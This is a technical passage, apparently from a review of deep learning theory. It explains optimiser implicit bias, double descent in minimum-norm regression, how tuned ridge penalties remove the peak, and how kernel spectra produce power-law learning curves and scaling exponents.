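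Practitioners often keep the step size constant or reduce it slowly, which changes the result. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. With a constant step size and more than two layers, no single non-constant convex function of the weights describes the solutions Adam reaches across all data sets. In each run, Adam's running averages settle into fixed proportions that depend on the path of training, and the weights tend to maximise a Euclidean margin weighted by those proportions. Changing only the starting weights can therefore change the final direction of the weights.

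Adam also adds a small constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The proofs of a max-norm bias omit ε because it is assumed to be negligible in practice. But gradients shrink as the loss falls, and once they are far below ε the division no longer evens out the steps, so Adam behaves like gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this change takes in a linear classifier. If the step size falls as 1/√t, the updates become gradient-like after on the order of (log(1/ε))² steps, or about 340 for the default ε, ignoring constants. The number of steps needed to get within a fixed small distance of the largest Euclidean margin grows as a power of 1/ε. In between, the classifier still has nearly the largest max-norm margin. The later shift towards the largest Euclidean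 margin can lower or raise the test error, depending on the data, long after the training error has reached zero.

The same kind of constant affects Muon. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that, for linear classifiers, Muon as implemented in practice converges to the same maximum-margin solution as gradient descent, not the spectral-norm one. Batch size can also change the solution. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin solution if it processes one example at a time, and to the max-norm one if it processes the full training set at each step.

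Most of this work concerns margins, and a larger margin in one norm does not imply a lower test error than a larger margin in another. Some direct evidence on test error comes from mirror descent, a family of methods that can find exact fits minimising functions other than Euclidean length. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (Varma and Hassibi, 2025) describes an experiment by Azizan and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a convolutional network of 11 million weights. The version based on the ℓ1 norm, which gave sparse weights, had a higher test error than ordinary stochastic gradient descent, so a bias towards sparse weights does not always help. The version based on the ℓ10 norm, which mainly penalises the largest weights, had the lowest test error of all. For linear regression, Varma and Hassibi proved that the best choice depends on the distribution of the true weights.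 These results do not settle whether good generalisation needs a particular optimiser, because most exact fits might do about equally well.

### Large steps and flat minima

The step size can rule out some exact fits. Near a minimum with curvature λ, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η. Gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum with curvature above 2/η, so larger steps restrict it to flatter minima.

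In a network with two weights, u and v, whose output is uv times the input, every pair with uv = 1 exactly fits a training example whose input and label are both 1. The curvature of the loss at such a pair is u² + v², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 can settle only where the curvature is at most 20, so it can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). Both pairs compute the same function, so they have the same test error. A flatter minimum therefore does not necessarily have lower test error, and any benefit depends on how flatness relates to the function in the particular network.

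In a linear model trained from zero with the square loss, the step size does not affect the final fit as long as training converges, because every step stays within the span of the inputs. In deeper models, the step size does affect the fit. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) studies networks like the squared-weight model above, but with more layers. In these networks, gradient descent with finite steps minimises the same kind of function as with infinitely small steps, but with a correction to the starting weights in the formula. The correction depends on the step size and the whole path of training, so changing the step size acts partly like changing the scale of the starting weights.

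### A case that no norm describes

Each bias described so far makes some measure of the weights' size small. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a simple problem in which this fails. The task is matrix completion, in which a model predicts the missing entries of a table (the test set) from the known ones (the training set). The model is a product of two or more weight matrices, and training minimises the square loss from small starting weights. Gunasekar and colleagues had conjectured that gradient descent then finds the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values.

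A two-by-two matrix has 1 in the top-right and bottom-left entries, 0 in the bottom-right, and a missing top-left entry. The nuclear norm and several other common norms are smallest when the missing entry is 0, and keeping any norm small keeps the entry within a bounded range. Every exact fit has determinant −1, since the determinant is the missing entry times 0, minus 1 times 1.

However, the product of the random starting matrices has a positive determinant with probability at least one half, and the determinant cannot change sign under infinitely small gradient steps. The top-left entry times the bottom-right entry must then stay larger than the product of the other two entries, which approaches 1. When the bottom-right entry falls to 0.01, the top-left entry must be about 100 or more. As the loss tends to zero, the top-left entry and every norm of the matrix grow without limit.

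Meanwhile the two rows become closer to proportional, so the matrix approaches rank 1. Razin and Cohen propose that gradient descent in such models tends to lower the rank, and they observed a similar tendency in experiments with tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a type of non-linear network. Their result does not conflict with the margin theorems, which concern classification with other losses. It does show that the implicit bias cannot be described in every case by a single norm, or even by a different norm for each network.

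### Does the gap between error and loss explain the learning curve?

Poggio and colleagues put the fall of test error at zero training error down to the difference between error and loss. They credited the point to Soudry and colleagues, whose argument concerns further training steps on the same data. Soudry and colleagues illustrated it with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, trained without regularisation:

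| Passes through the data | 50 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| Error on held-back images | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.92% | 8.9% |
| Loss on held-back images | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |

The distinction between error and loss explains how training can continue to change a network that makes no mistakes on its training set, and why the loss on held-back images rises while the error on them falls. As the weights grow, the network becomes more confident about all its answers, including the wrong ones, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. The error falls by only 0.02 percentage points between 2,000 and 4,000 passes, which is two images in 10,000.

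Extra training steps may have contributed a little to Poggio and colleagues' curve. They used 70 passes at every sample size, so the network took 700 steps with 1,000 images and 7,000 steps with 10,000 images. Holding the number of steps fixed would separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more images. The table above suggests that steps taken at zero training error matter little, although it comes from a different network and a much later stage of training.

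Cross-entropy gives a gradient even for examples that the network already classifies correctly, so adding such examples can still improve the boundary. But the network misclassifies many added examples before it trains on them. With a test error of 30%, it gets about 300 of the next 1,000 images wrong and has to change its function to fit them. The training error is zero at both sample sizes only because experimenters measure it after the fit.

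The explanation also fails when training continues indefinitely. For a linear classifier on separable data, the maximum-margin direction depends only on the training set. Once the weights point in that direction, lowering the cross-entropy further doesn't change any classifications, but adding training examples can still move the boundary.

In regression with the square loss, an exact fit makes every residual zero, so further training cannot reduce the training loss, but the test error still falls as the number of examples n grows. In a noiseless linear model with p equally strong features, the minimum-norm fit to n examples leaves on average a fraction 1 − n/p of the initial error. The sparse and minimum-norm fits of Woodworth and colleagues also improve with more examples, but at very different rates, even though both models minimise the square loss, which also measures their test error.

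## Test error as an exact function of sample size in linear regression

An exact formula gives the expected test error of the minimum-norm solution in linear regression as a function of the sample size n, even when the labels are noisy. Test error can fall as n grows while the model still fits every training example perfectly. But if the labels are noisy, adding examples raises the test error as n approaches the number of weights.

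Let each input x have d features, all independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is

y = β·x + ε,

where β holds the true weights and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The model uses all d features, so it has d weights. Let w be the weights that gradient descent reaches from zero, which for n below d are the minimum-norm solution.

Test error in regression is the average squared difference between prediction and label on new examples. Noise in the new labels adds σ² regardless of the model. The remainder is the excess error, which for these features equals ‖w − β‖², the squared distance between the learned weights and the true ones. A model that predicts zero for every input has an excess error of ‖β‖².

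### The signal that the examples miss

Suppose first that there is no noise. The learned weights w are a combination of the n training inputs, and they must agree with β on each of those inputs. That makes w the projection of β onto the span of the inputs, and the error is the part of β at right angles to all of them. Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction, so their span is a random n-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. On average it captures a fraction n/d of the squared length of β, and the model misses the rest:

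missed signal = (1 − n/d)‖β‖².

With d = 1,000 and ‖β‖² = 1, the excess error is 0.9 at n = 100, 0.5 at n = 500 and 0.1 at n = 900. The model fits the training set exactly at all three sizes. Each new example lowers the expected error by 0.001, and with 1,000 examples the model recovers β completely.

Each extra example helps the linear model by determining the rule along one more direction. In nearest-neighbour prediction, extra examples help by putting a stored input closer to each new input, but in 1,000 dimensions a few hundred more examples hardly change those distances.

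### The noise that the exact fit absorbs

When the labels are noisy, an exact fit must also fit the noise. Let ε₁ be the noise on the first example, and let u be the part of x₁ orthogonal to the other n − 1 inputs. The shortest change in the weights that fits ε₁ without changing the predictions on the other examples is along u and has squared length ε₁²/‖u‖².

The other inputs leave d − n + 1 dimensions free, so ‖u‖² is a sum of d − n + 1 squared standard Gaussian variables. The reciprocal of such a sum averages 1/(d − n − 1), provided that n is at most d − 2. The noise on different examples is independent, so the cross terms average to zero and the n contributions simply add up. These movements lie within the span of the inputs, at right angles to the missed signal, so by Pythagoras

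excess error = (1 − n/d)‖β‖² + σ² n/(d − n − 1).

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, proved this formula and presented it alongside the older result for ordinary least squares. With at least d + 2 examples, the excess error comes only from noise and equals σ² d/(n − d − 1). For n = d − 1, d and d + 1, the expected error is infinite. Any single training set still gives a finite error, but the average is dominated by rare sets in which one input lies almost entirely within the span of the others.

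An input with 1,000 features has a squared length of about 1,000. In a sample of 100 inputs, about 901 of that squared length lies outside the span of the other 99, so a small change in the weights is enough to fit a noisy label. In a sample of 1,000, only about 1 lies outside the span of the others, so fitting the same noisy label requires a very large change in the weights.

### Where more data raises the error

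The table works the formula through for d = 1,000, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.1.

| Examples | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Excess error | Mean squared training residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.011 | 0.911 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 683 | 0.317 | 0.216 | 0.533 | 0 |
| 900 | 0.100 | 0.909 | 1.009 | 0 |
| 990 | 0.010 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 1.010 | 1.010 | 0.009 |
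| 2,000 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.090 |

The test error falls until n = 683, rises to a peak around n = 1,000 and then falls again, a pattern called sample-wise double descent. With 900 examples, the model does slightly worse than one that always predicts zero. It needs about 1,190 examples to match its error at 683. This pattern can't be seen in the training residual, which is zero up to the peak and then grows while the test error falls.

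For large d, the turning point is at about n = d(1 − σ/‖β‖). Weaker noise moves it closer to the threshold, and if the noise is stronger than the signal, the error rises from the first sample.

In *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, Nakkiran (2019) simulated the case σ² = 0.01, where the turning point is near n = 900, and the average over 50 runs closely matched the theory. Nakkiran describes the rise in test error as an unusual trade-off between bias, the error of the average fit over many training sets, and variance, the scatter of individual fits around that average. Textbooks usually present this trade-off as a result of changing the model, but here only the sample size changes. In the example in the table, as n increases from 100 to 500 to 900, the squared bias falls from 0.81 to 0.25 to 0.01, while the variance rises from 0.10 to 0.35 to 1.00.

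*Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives the distribution of the error as well as its mean. Under certain assumptions, the confidence intervals at different sample sizes confirm that more data hurts, which suggests that the rise is not just the effect of rare bad training sets on the average.

Past the peak, the test error given by the formula falls with every added example. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) proves a similar guarantee for regression with Gaussian features and noise, where the model must also estimate the noise level and is scored by log loss. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, found the proofs. The guarantee covers only samples large enough for the expected loss to be finite, so it does not apply to exact fits with fewer examples than weights.

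### The same peak as the model grows

The formula also covers the better-known form of double descent, in which the sample stays fixed and the model grows. Suppose 100 features determine the label and the model uses p of them, chosen at random. The omitted features still affect the label, but they are independent of the ones the model uses, so they act as additional noise.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu plotted this case for 40 examples with ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. Their formula gives the following test errors, with the noise in the new labels included:

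| Features used | 0 | 20 | 38 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 1.04 | 1.72 | 25.7 | 3.04 | 1.11 | 0.67 |

The fit becomes exact at p = 40, where the expected error is infinite. Beyond that, extra features let the model fit the noise with smaller weights and leave less of the signal outside the model. The largest model is best here. This result depends on choosing the features without knowing the true weights. If someone who knew them added the most useful features first, the best model would have no more features than examples.

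Features missing from the model act as noise, so a peak can appear even when the labels contain no noise. If these features carry a signal of 0.1, they add as much to the peak as label noise with variance 0.1.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) named double descent and demonstrated it on real data in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They trained models with random features, which are two-layer networks with a fixed first layer, on 10,000 MNIST digits. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier was useless. With more features, it fell below the best error of any smaller model. A network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits in ten classes, produced a similar curve. Its test error peaked at about 40,000 weights (4,000 examples times ten outputs), or only about 50 hidden neurons.

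They attribute the second descent to the norm of the solution. A larger model has more exact fits to choose from, so the smallest norm among them can be lower. When they fitted a function of one variable to ten points using random ReLU features, the rescaled norm of the coefficients was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 features was visibly smoother.

Researchers had observed much earlier that test error can peak as sample size grows. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) points to experiments with minimum-norm linear classifiers published by Vallet, Cailton and Refregier in 1989. Adding examples to a fixed model approaches the peak from the overparameterised side, while adding weights at a fixed sample size approaches it from the underparameterised side.

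### Evidence from deep networks

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in deep networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They located a network's threshold by its effective model complexity, which is much like the capacity that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues later measured, except that it also depends on training time. They hypothesised that test error behaves unusually when the sample size is near the effective model complexity.

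More training examples lower the curve of test error against model size as a whole. They also shift its peak towards larger models, because a larger sample is harder to fit. A network that is well past the peak with a small sample may therefore be at the peak with a larger one.

The clearest case of more data doing harm came from transformers trained to translate German into English. For a range of model sizes, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000, even with no noise added to the data. A second experiment varied the sample size for two fixed transformer sizes, and each had a range where adding sentence pairs raised the test loss.

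The effect was milder in image classifiers, which were five-layer convolutional networks of different widths trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with 10% or 20% of the training labels made wrong. For some widths, doubling the number of training images did not lower the test error, and in one setting even quadrupling it did not. For these widths, the plot of test error against sample size usually has a long plateau rather than a peak. Much narrower and much wider networks did benefit from the extra images.

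The translation experiment measured loss, while the image experiment measured error. This difference matters because loss can rise through overconfidence alone, as it did in the experiment of Soudry and colleagues. Overconfidence may not fully explain the translation result, since the transformers were trained with label smoothing, which discourages it. Still, the evidence that more data makes a deep network give more wrong answers is weaker than the paper's subtitle, "Where Bigger Models and More Data Hurt", suggests.

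Label noise strengthened every form of double descent but was not necessary for it. On CIFAR-100, test error peaked as the networks grew even with the original labels. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues think the underlying cause is a mismatch between the model and the task, which label noise conveniently imitates. That agrees with the linear formula, in which missing features and label noise have the same effect. Nobody has an equivalent formula for deep networks. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the peak as rigorously understood in linear, random-feature and kernel models, and the situation in nonlinear deep networks as more complex.

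Test error can also peak more than once. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes earlier work on random-feature models and deep networks in which test error peaked at two sample sizes because of label noise and the nonlinearity of the activation function.

### A tuned penalty removes the peak

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, so training minimises

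‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²,

where the rows of X are the training inputs. The effect is easiest to see along the separate directions of the data, whose strengths are the singular values γᵢ of X. An exact fit multiplies the noise along a direction by 1/γᵢ, which is enormous when γᵢ is close to zero, as some of them are near the threshold. Ridge regression multiplies it by γᵢ/(γᵢ² + λ), which can never exceed 1/(2√λ).

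Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that the best penalty for independent, equally strong Gaussian features is λ = dσ²/‖β‖² at every sample size. The expected excess error is then the average of

σ²/(γ₁² + λ) + … + σ²/(γ_d² + λ),

counting γᵢ as zero in directions that the examples do not reach. A new example can raise these singular values but never lower them, so no term can grow and the error cannot rise. The same holds for any larger penalty, although the error itself is then higher.

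In the example with 1,000 features and σ² = 0.1, the best λ is 100. A standard approximation for large d gives these excess errors:

| Examples | Exact fit | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 900 | 1.01 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 0.27 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 (least squares) | 0.08 |

The ridge penalty makes almost no difference to test error at 100 examples but reduces it greatly near the threshold. With the penalty, the model no longer fits the training examples exactly. The additional examples do contain useful information, and test error therefore rises because the unpenalised model fits noisy data exactly.

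The best penalty λ depends on the noise and the true weights, which are unknown in practice. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) showed that choosing λ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on examples left out of the fit, does as well as using the best λ in large samples. With equally strong features, the tuned ridge solution has lower test error than the minimum-norm solution at every ratio of weights to examples. If the strongest features carry most of the signal, the best penalty may be zero, and ridge then has no advantage.

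Even with a tuned penalty, test error can rise with more examples. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues constructed a case with two features. With probability 0.98, an example shows only the first feature and has the label 1. Otherwise it shows only the second, and its label is 20 or −20 at random. With the best penalty for each sample size, the expected test error is below 8.157 for one example and above 8.179 for two. Noise accounts for 8 of the error in both cases. The error rises because the same penalty applies to both features, although the first is best fitted with no penalty and the second with a very large one. The increase is tiny, and they conjectured that test error does not rise with Gaussian features of unequal strength and uniform noise.

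They also tested the tuned penalty in settings the theory does not cover. With 500 random ReLU features on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, test error fell steadily as the sample grew. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, tuned weight decay largely removed the peak in test error as model size increased, but the best weight decay differed between model sizes. The CIFAR-100 experiment did not vary the number of training images. Early stopping works similarly, by preventing an exact fit to the training data. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found no case in which more data hurt a network whose training was stopped at the best moment.

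### How often real learning curves rise

In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured learning curves for many standard algorithms on 72 classification data sets, mostly small tables of measurements. They repeated each curve 25 times with different splits of the data and counted a rise only if it was statistically significant. When the features were not rescaled, test error rose somewhere along 11.1% of the curves. In 7.1% it rose and had not recovered by the largest sample, and 4.4% had a double-descent peak. Their criterion allows for up to 5% of curves showing a pattern by chance, so the overall figure of 4.4% for peaks is weak evidence by itself.

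The differences between algorithms are more informative. The next table gives the share of curves that were ill-behaved, meaning that the error rose or the gains from extra data did not shrink steadily.

| Algorithm | Ill-behaved curves |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Ridge classifier | 17.0% |
| Neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 27.9% |
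| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |

Linear discriminant analysis is closely related to least squares, and its peaks occurred where the number of examples roughly equalled the number of features, as the theory predicts. The neural networks' irregularities mostly disappeared when Yan and colleagues standardised the features. Some of the networks' peaks were side effects of how batch size interacted with sample size. All the algorithms ran with default settings, so the ridge classifier's 17% does not contradict the theorem about tuned penalties.

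*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the peak is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with scale, and suggests that standard practices such as early stopping may be the reason.

Distance from the threshold could be another reason, but the linear model in this section cannot show how a network benefits from it. With a million equally strong features, 50,000 examples, and again ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the fitted noise adds only 0.005 to the error, too little to cause a peak. But the missed signal adds 0.95, so the model has learned almost nothing. Image networks with more than a million weights learn a great deal from 50,000 photographs, so the assumption that all features are equally strong must be badly wrong for them.

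## Why test error falls as a power of the sample size

In many experiments, test error falls roughly in proportion to n^(−β), where β is a positive number called the exponent. Under this power law, every tenfold increase in n divides the error by 10^β. In the linear model with equally strong features, the missed signal instead falls by the same amount with each example. Power laws appear when some features are much stronger than others.

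### Kernel regression and its spectrum

Kernel regression is linear regression on a fixed list of features computed from each input. The list may be infinitely long, but the computer never has to store it, because the minimum-norm fit depends only on the dot products between the feature lists of pairs of inputs, and a function called the kernel gives these directly. For two inputs a distance s apart, the Gaussian kernel is e^(−s²/2w²), where w is its width. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its kernel values with the n training inputs, and solving n linear equations gives the weights that make the fit exact.

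The neural tangent kernel connects this method to networks. An infinitely wide network trained to zero training loss by gradient descent on the square loss learns the same function as kernel regression with that kernel, if the network's outputs start at zero. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) use this result in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*.

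The eigenvectors of the features' covariance give uncorrelated directions, each of which is a function of the input. The eigenvalue eᵢ is the strength of direction i, and the spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest. To add a function of unit size along direction i, the model needs weights of squared length 1/eᵢ. The minimum-norm fit therefore uses strong directions as far as they can account for the labels. With common kernels, the strong directions vary slowly with the input, while the weak ones capture fine detail.

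### The learning-curve formula

The target is the function that generates the labels, apart from any noise. Let tᵢ be the target power in direction i, meaning the squared size of the target's component there, and let σ² be the variance of the label noise. Bordelon and colleagues derived a formula for the expected squared test error of kernel regression, extending work by Sollich from around 2000. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, put it in a simpler form. For an exact fit, the first step is to find the threshold k, the positive number that satisfies

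n = e₁/(e₁ + k) + e₂/(e₂ + k) + …

The remaining quantities follow from k:

Lᵢ = eᵢ/(eᵢ + k)

A = n/(n − L₁² − L₂² − …)

test error = A × [(1 − L₁)² t₁ + (1 − L₂)² t₂ + … + σ²].

Lᵢ is the learned fraction of direction i, the share of the target's component that the fitted function contains on average. It is close to 1 if eᵢ is far above the threshold, one half if they are equal, and close to 0 if eᵢ is far below. More examples lower the threshold, so weaker directions come within reach. If the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on (eᵢ = 1/i²), the learned fractions are as follows:

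| Direction | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10th | 31% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 100th | 0.4% | 29% | 98% |
| 1,000th | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 29% |

The learned fractions Lᵢ always add up to n, so each new example adds one unit of learning, spread over the directions. Direction i receives a share proportional to Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ), which is largest when the direction is half learned. The share is small for the first few directions, which are already almost fully learned, and for the very weak ones, which are still almost entirely unlearned.

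A is the amplification factor. The part of the target that the model has not learned acts like noise in the training labels. An exact fit must fit this part along with any real noise, which distorts the fitted function and adds to the test error. With eᵢ = 1/i², the squared learned fractions add up to about n/2, so A is about 2 at every sample size. If the spectrum instead drops sharply after the first n directions, their learned fractions are all close to 1, so the denominator of A is close to zero and the test error is very large, which is the double-descent peak. A also multiplies σ², so it determines how much fitting noisy labels increases the test error.

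When all d features are equally strong, the learned fraction of each is n/d and A is d/(d − n). If there is also no noise, the formula reduces to the missed signal of the linear model.

Simon and colleagues proved that the learned fractions sum to n for every training set, however small. A kernel that learns some directions sooner must therefore learn others later, so no kernel can do well on all targets. One example they give is the parity problem, where the task is to tell whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. When the number of bits d is odd, the kernel of any fully connected network has an expected squared error of at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))² times its starting value. With 21 bits and 100,000 examples, at least about 82% of the error remains.

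The test-error formula has a weaker basis. Simon and colleagues assume that replacing the features with independent Gaussian ones of the same strength does not change the test error. Bordelon and colleagues reach the same result by two approximate methods, one from statistical physics. Much of the support for the formula comes from experiments.

### From the spectrum to the exponent

Suppose the eigenvalues fall as eᵢ = i^(−a) and the target power as tᵢ = i^(−b), with a and b both above 1 so that the sums are finite. The sum that defines the threshold k is roughly the number of eigenvalues above k. The threshold is therefore within a constant factor of the nth eigenvalue and falls as n^(−a).

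Directions far beyond the nth are almost entirely unlearned. The target power they hold is about

n^(−b) + (n + 1)^(−b) + … ≈ n^(−(b−1))/(b − 1).

Directions before the nth are mostly learned, but a fraction of about k/eᵢ is still missing, which is proportional to (i/n)^a. Each contributes an error proportional to i^(−b)(i/n)^(2a). If b − 1 is less than 2a, the largest part of this sum comes from directions near the nth, and the total again falls as n^(−(b−1)). If b − 1 is greater than 2a, the first few directions dominate and the total falls as n^(−2a). The amplification factor settles near the constant a, so it does not affect the exponent. Without label noise,

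test error ∝ n^(−β), where β is the smaller of b − 1 and 2a.

Bordelon and colleagues obtained the same exponent from their formula. If b = 1.4, using ten times as many examples divides the error by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, and halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many examples. If b = 1.1, using ten times as many examples divides the error by only 1.26, and halving it takes 1,024 times as many. The next table applies the full formula with eᵢ = 1/i² and no noise, and gives the test error as a share of the error from always predicting zero.

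| Examples | b = 1.4 | b = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 118% |
| 1,000 | 10.4% | 94.5% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 75.1% |
| 100,000 | 1.6% | 59.6% |

The model fits its training set exactly in every row.

With b = 1.1, test error is higher with 100 examples than with no data. The unlearned power has fallen to 59% of the total, but the amplification factor doubles it. Simon and colleagues attribute such early rises to the model wrongly fitting signal from a weak direction with stronger ones. At small n, the error for a target along a single direction rises if that direction's eigenvalue is less than half the ratio of the sum of squared eigenvalues to the sum of eigenvalues. With eᵢ = 1/i², that includes every direction except the first. This rise needs no sharp cutoff in the spectrum, so it is separate from double descent.

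The cap of 2a applies when the target is very smooth compared with the functions the kernel favours. *Generalization error of spectral algorithms*, a 2024 paper on power-law spectra, attributes the cap to the model's failure to fit the target's main features closely enough. For some exponents, the best algorithm would even overlearn the training data, as ridge regression would with a negative penalty. Since a is above 1, the cap is above 2, so it doesn't affect targets whose error falls slowly. A fixed ridge penalty, however, can slow learning at any smoothness because it keeps the threshold from falling faster than 1/n, which divides the exponent by a.

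A power law also requires the kernel's eigenvalues to decline steadily. For Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions and a wide Gaussian kernel, they instead come in groups, with 20 equal eigenvalues for linear functions followed by 210 equal ones for quadratic functions. Bordelon and colleagues found that in this case the test error dropped sharply near 20 and 210 examples when the ridge penalty was small.

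### Exponents measured on images

In *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019) measured exponents on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They reduced each data set to two classes, odd and even digits for MNIST and two groups of five classes for CIFAR-10, and trained Gaussian and Laplace kernels on samples of increasing size. The Laplace kernel depends on e^(−s/w), while the Gaussian depends on e^(−s²/2w²), so the Laplace kernel produces rougher functions. They averaged each curve over 400 runs.

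To predict the exponents, they computed the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix on a large sample and measured how much of the labels' power lay in the eigenvectors after the nth. The rate at which this remainder shrank as n grew gave b.

| Data set | Measured β | Estimated b | Predicted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 0.4 | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 0.1 | 1.07 | 0.07 |

The prediction is good, but it uses the labels of a large sample, so it cannot be used to forecast a learning curve from a few examples. The measured exponents were nearly the same for both kernels, and for both classification error and squared error. Spigler and colleagues could not explain why the choice of kernel and task made so little difference.

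They also tested the exponent on artificial targets, including a case in which the cap applies. They proved a version of the formula for training inputs on a regular grid and checked it numerically for random points on spheres. A target drawn from a Gaussian kernel is infinitely smooth, but when a Laplace kernel learns it, the cap limits the predicted exponent to 2(1 + 1/d) in d dimensions. The measured exponents moved towards this value as the sample size grew.

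Exponents of 0.4 and 0.1 are surprisingly large for inputs with so many pixels. If we know only a limit on how fast the target function can change, the best guaranteed exponent is 1/d, where d is the number of pixels. For MNIST, with 784 pixels, that is about 0.001. In the artificial setting, an exponent of β requires a target with about βd/2 derivatives. An exponent of 0.4 on MNIST would therefore require about 157 derivatives, which is implausible for a function that separates odd digits from even ones.

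The number of pixels, however, greatly overstates how many ways the images can vary. Spigler and colleagues measured how the distance from an image to its nearest neighbour shrinks as the sample size n grows. If the data fill d dimensions, this distance falls as n^(−1/d). They found effective dimensions of about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. With these dimensions, the target needs only about three derivatives for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10.

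### Dimension, examples and weights

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applies the same distance argument to deep networks. It assumes that the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface and that a network with many more weights than examples fits the training set exactly. If the network is close to linear between neighbouring training points, its error at a new input is proportional to the squared distance to the nearest one. The squared loss is then proportional to the fourth power of that distance. Halving the distance takes 2^d times as many examples, so the loss falls as n^(−4/d).

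In experiments where one network generated the labels and another learned them, the exponents closely followed 4/d. The relation was less clear for real image sets. With the dimensions that Spigler and colleagues measured, 4/d would be 0.27 for MNIST and 0.11 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 value is close to the kernel exponent measured on that dataset, but the MNIST value is well below the measured one.

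On a d-dimensional surface, the eigenvalues of a kernel with t continuous derivatives must fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+t/d)), where i is the eigenvalue's rank. If they fall no faster than this, and the target power decays at the same rate, the learning exponent is t/d. A higher dimension therefore means a flatter spectrum and a test error that falls more slowly as the sample grows.

Bahri and colleagues call this kind of scaling resolution-limited, because extra examples let the model resolve finer detail. In the variance-limited case, the model has far more examples than weights, and its loss approaches a floor set by its size. The distance from that floor falls as 1/n regardless of the data. They observed exponents close to 1 in networks with about a thousand weights trained on much larger samples. The same split applies to network size. When a network has far more weights than examples,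 widening it reduces the remaining random variation in its predictions, and the distance between the loss and its floor falls as 1/width.

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) points out that both kinds of scaling occur in the same model, depending on which resource is increased. Increasing the scarcer resource gives the data-dependent exponent, and increasing the more plentiful one gives an exponent of 1. Examples are the scarcer resource for a network that has more weights than it needs to fit its data exactly.

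Bahri and colleagues also merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones and trained wide residual networks, a type of convolutional network, on the relabelled images. The merging changed the loss but not the exponent, whereas adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images changed the exponent strongly. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the images than on how people divide them into classes. These experiments used the same number of training steps for every sample size, so longer training on larger samples does not explain the fall in loss.

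*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) reports that exponents are often around 0.1 across many architectures and tasks, and still describes the reason for neural scaling laws as unclear. Exponents can be much larger for images. Spigler and colleagues cite values of 0.3 to 0.5 for leading classifiers on ImageNet.

### Predicting a curve from the covariance of the data

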